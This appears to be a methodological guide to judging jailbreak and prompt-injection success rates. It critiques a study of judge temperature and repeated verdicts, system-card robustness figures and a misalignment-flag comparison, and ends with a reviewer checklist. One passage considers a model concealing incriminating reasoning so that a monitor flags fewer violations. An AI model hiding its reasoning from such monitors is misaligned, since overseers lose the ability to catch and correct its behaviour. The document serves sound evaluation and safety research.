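A single safe verdict makes the product zero, so a jailbreak succeeds only if all *k* verdicts are "harmful". These were the effects of changing the definition and the settings:

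| Change | Effect on the measured ASR |
|---|---|
| Require ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one | 12 to 24 points lower |
| Raise the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 when scoring | 15 to 54 points lower |
| Require ten harmful verdicts instead of one during the search for prompts | 12 to 30 points higher |
| Raise the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 when scoring | Up to 18 points in either direction |
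| Start the attack from a different random seed | Usually up to 20 points, but 50 in one case |

PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80% under the ten-verdict rule. The ranking of the attacks did not change, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

#### A stricter rule can only lower the rate

Any jailbreak judged successful ten times was also judged successful the first time, so requiring ten such verdicts can never raise the success rate. A drop in the rate is therefore not evidence that the original rate was too high. If a judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, that response has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

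In the paper's example, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline, and the judge accepts each borderline response half the time. With one verdict per response, the ASR can range from 70% to 100% and averages 85%. The single verdict makes the rate noisy without biasing it. Under the ten-verdict rule, the ASR is almost always 70%.

The ten-verdict rule, which counts a response as harmful only if all ten verdicts do, gives the right rate only if none of the three borderline responses is harmful. If all three are, the true rate is 100% and the rule gives the worst estimate. A critic could instead have counted a response as harmful if *any* of the ten verdicts did. That would have raised the rates, and the critic could have concluded by the same reasoning that published figures are systematically too low.

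A judge whose verdicts vary at random can inflate the success rate of an attack that stops at the first harmful verdict. The attack will sometimes stop at a verdict the judge gave by chance, and the inflation occurs if the paper counts that verdict as the final score. A team could measure the inflation by scoring every saved success once more and comparing the two rates. The drop in the rate from one fresh verdict to ten does not measure it, because the rate from a single fresh verdict is already free of this inflation.

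#### Agreement is not accuracy

A judge can make the same mistake ten times, so a prompt that passes every evaluation may not be harmful, although Monteuuis and colleagues call it "genuinely harmful". Keyword matching gives the same verdict every time, yet it counted Vicuna's garbled translations as harmful letters. Monteuuis and colleagues did not compare Llama Guard's verdicts with human labels, so their study cannot show whether the one-verdict or ten-verdict rate was closer to the truth.

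The fall in the rate also does not show that the jailbreaks are unreliable. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the rate was the same for one verdict and for ten, and they correctly conclude that the entire fall came from the judge's randomness. Yet their abstract describes the fall as what happens when a prompt has to succeed on more than one attempt. An attacker who sends the same prompt ten times gets ten new responses, and the experiment did not measure how many of those would be harmful.

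The gain from a stricter search is also hard to interpret. Testing each candidate prompt up to ten times can take many more responses than testing it once, so part of the gain may come from the extra responses. In some configurations, the same judge filtered the prompts and scored them, which favours prompts that suit that judge.

#### Ten prompts or a thousand

The size of the test is unclear. When discussing the effect of the random seed, the researchers refer to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", in which one changed result makes a difference of ten percentage points. The 50-point spread in the table would then come from five prompts. But in an appendix, they calculate their confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, or 5,000 runs.

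The rates quoted in the text (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of two, as they would be if each came from 50 runs (ten prompts with five seeds each). This is weak evidence, and the 15-point difference in the table does not fit the pattern. But the number of runs greatly affects how precise the rates are. With 5,000 independent runs, a rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 81%. With 50, the interval is 67% to 89%, and even that is too narrow because the 50 runs repeat the same ten prompts.

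#### Opposite accounts of temperature

Monteuuis and colleagues write in their introduction that raising the judge's temperature "inflates single-shot ASR by up to 54 percentage points", but in their results they write that raising it "collapses ASR by 15 to 54 percentage points". The largest change was Crescendo's fall from 86% to 32%, which occurred under the ten-verdict rule, not with a single verdict.

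The results section is probably right, since a simple calculation gives an effect in the same direction. A response that the judge would call harmful 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 passes every time at a temperature of 0, because the judge then always picks the likelier verdict. At 1, it passes a single verdict 60% of the time and ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. For a response that the judge would call harmful 40% of the time at 1, increasing the temperature from 0 to 1 raises the chance of passing a single verdict from zero to 40%. So a higher temperature can raise or lower a single-verdict rate, but it usually lowers a ten-verdict rate.

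The abstract contains a smaller discrepancy. It reports a drop of up to 30 points when repeated success is required, but the largest drop in the results is 24 points.

#### What still stands

The 12-to-24-point fall gets very different ratings depending on the question:

| Domain | How much does the ten-verdict rule change the rate on these models? | How far do published rates exceed the truth? |
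|---|---|---|
| Participants | Not enough information, because the number of prompts is unclear | High concern about applicability, because the study tested five lightly protected models and did not sample published results |
| Index test | Low risk, because the attacks are well known and the main settings are stated | Some concern about applicability, because other attacks may behave differently |
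| Target condition | Low risk, because the question is about the judge's own verdicts | High risk, because nobody compared the verdicts with human labels |
| Analysis | Not enough information, because the intervals depend on the number of prompts | High risk, because the definition guarantees that the rate cannot rise |

The study is useful on the narrower question. It shows that two papers with the same attack, model and judge can report success rates tens of points apart if they use different judge temperatures or numbers of verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues are right to ask researchers to report both. The ranking of attacks did not change, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who compares attacks within a single study, though this result covers only these models and judges.

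Setting the judge's temperature to zero is a cheap way to make its verdicts repeatable, but it does not always work on commercial models. The researchers sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at a temperature of zero. Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%. (Differently worded answers can still contain the same verdict, so this overstates the problem for judges.)

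The broader claim of systematic inflation remains unproven. Fang and colleagues' reproductions averaged almost exactly the published rates, which is evidence against a large bias from lucky runs. They do not rule out a bias shared by all judges of the same kind, because a rerun with such a judge would repeat it.

### A developer's system card

Developers' reports need the same scrutiny, and they often influence decisions more than academic papers do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

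The sentence with these figures does not include the number of requests. With 200 requests, the 95% interval for Astra's refusal rate would be about 87% to 95%, and with 2,000 it would be 90% to 93%. Chance alone would not explain a gap of 32.5 points in either case, so how OpenAI chose the requests matters more than how many there were.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote these prompts when told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. In the second, attackers converse with the model and adapt their strategy to its answers.

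| Domain | What the text on jailbreaks states | What it does not state |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The subjects of the fixed prompts; their design against earlier models; half come from an attacker not used in training | The number of prompts; the rule for keeping or discarding them |
| Index test | Success for different attacker budgets in the conversational test; production safeguards switched off | The length of the conversations; the attackers' computing costs |
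| Target condition | The fixed test measures refusal to give unsafe help; the conversational test measures whether an answer could meaningfully help with harm | Who or what judged the answers; how often people checked; the judge's error rates |
| Analysis | 95% intervals for the fixed test; a rule that one unsafe answer in *n* attempts counts as a failure | The number of goals; whether the intervals allow for similar prompts; any failed or excluded runs |

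The missing details may also be in the card's tables, its appendices or the work it cites on GPT-Red, one of the attacker models. Until the reader finds them, the right rating is "not enough information" rather than "high risk".

#### Prompts aimed at the older model

OpenAI discloses the clearest threat to the comparison. It warns that readers should expect low refusal rates for the older models, because the attackers designed the fixed prompts to beat them.

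Suppose two equally robust models each refuse 60% of a large pool of attacks, with no connection between which attacks they refuse. If a team keeps only the attacks that worked on the older model, that model will have refused none of them, while the newer one will refuse about 60% and look far safer than the older one, although it is not. OpenAI does not describe filtering prompts this strictly, and attacks that beat one model often beat its successor, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

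The fixed set is still a good test of whether known jailbreaks continue to work, but a poor basis for estimating how much more robust Astra is against attackers in general.

Using an attacker that was not part of training guards against a different problem, which is that Astra may have learned to resist one attacker's habits. The text gives no separate rates for the two halves of the prompts, but because the halves are equal in size, the failure rate on the held-out half is at most twice the overall rate. If Astra refused 95% of all prompts, it refused at least 90% of the held-out ones.

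The conversational test is stronger evidence for the comparison because its attackers can adapt to whichever model they face. OpenAI held these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra again did better than earlier models. So OpenAI's claim that Astra is more robust than Sol has reasonable support, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

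Readers can also use the confidence interval to estimate a missing prompt count. If a model refuses 90% of prompts and the interval extends three points in each direction, the test probably had about 380 prompts, assuming the calculation treated them as independent.

#### The layer under test

OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in its products. This raises a concern about applicability for readers who want to know what an ordinary user could extract from ChatGPT, where the success rate is probably lower. The configuration is the right one for measuring how well the model would resist if the other safeguards failed.

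The missing checks on the judge matter in both cases, but the direction of any error is uncertain. The judge could make Astra look safer by missing harmful answers or less safe by flagging harmless ones. The judge's error rates may also differ between Astra and Sol.

#### From 96.23% to 99.79%

OpenAI also tested prompt injection through third-party content. The share of queries on which the model resisted the injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That gain of less than four points cut the failure rate by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

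These rates are per query, so someone who uses an agent all day faces a higher risk. If failures were independent, an agent that met 100 such attacks would have a 98% chance of failing at least once at the older rate and a 19% chance at the newer one. At the newer rate, 1,000 attacks would raise that chance to 88%. These figures are probably too high because failures probably cluster on certain attacks, but resisting 99.79% of attacks per query still does not mean that an attacker will nearly always fail.

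OpenAI trained Astra against an automated red-teaming agent and used automated GPT-Red attacks in its internal prompt-injection tests. If the attacks in training and testing were similar, the model may be less robust against unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also tested its models with Gray Swan, an outside security company, which is a useful check on this.

#### Half as many flags

In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Readers know the number of tasks, but to interpret the comparison they also need to know how many violations went unflagged for each model.

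That question is important because OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If each model commits 100 violations, and a monitor that reads this reasoning catches 80 of Sol's and 40 of Astra's, Astra will receive half as many flags for the same behaviour.

There is no evidence that this happened. OpenAI's findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and its other alignment tests also favour Astra. A blind reading of unflagged transcripts from both models would show how much of the difference is real.

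#### Clean results and rechecked successes

In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has not found evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. How much this should reassure a reader depends on how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one exists. If the chance was 90%, finding nothing would divide the odds that one exists by ten, but if it was 20%, the odds would fall by only a fifth. The card has a separate section on internal and external robustness testing, which a reader should consult before giving the summary much weight.

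*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, states its scope more plainly. It covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of attack. Its researchers had every apparent success independently judged a second time, which is a better check than most papers report, though it cannot catch successes that the first judge missed.

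### If you have ten minutes

If the paper claims only that a model can fail, look for one reproducible response and skip the rest. For a success rate, work through these questions in order:

1. **What is the figure?** Try to complete this sentence from the abstract, the main table and the methods: "The method achieved ___ of ___ goals on ___, with up to ___ tries each, according to ___." Any blank that remains is something to look for in the appendix.
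2. **What would have happened without the method?** Find the success rate of the plain request with the same number of tries. For an audit, find how many sound models it flagged.
3. **Who read the responses?** Look for the number that people checked and the errors they found, including among results reported as clean.
4. **Had the team seen the test before?** Check whether it chose its settings on the same goals and models that it used for the final score.
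5. **Does the result apply?** Compare the models, the safeguards and the attacker's budget with the situation that concerns you.

The order matters because the later answers are hard to use if the figure is unclear. Questions about applicability can wait until the result seems worth applying.

Some differences should stop a comparison altogether, even if each figure is sound by itself:

- One method had many more tries than the other, as with 392 responses against one.
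- The judges differed, or the same judge used different instructions, temperatures or numbers of verdicts.
- One rate counts goals and the other counts attempts.
- The goals or model versions differed, and the team did not match them or draw them at random from the same range.
- The team tuned its own method and ran the other at default settings.
- Someone selected the prompts because they had beaten one of the models.
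- The two rates exclude different cases, such as refusals in one and crashes in the other.

A reader can sometimes correct an unfair comparison between two success rates by recalculating both from published results for each goal and attempt. Unequal numbers of tries are the easiest problem to correct, because the results of the longer experiment usually include those of a shorter one. Correcting for different judges requires scoring the saved responses again, and correcting for prompts selected against one model requires a new test.
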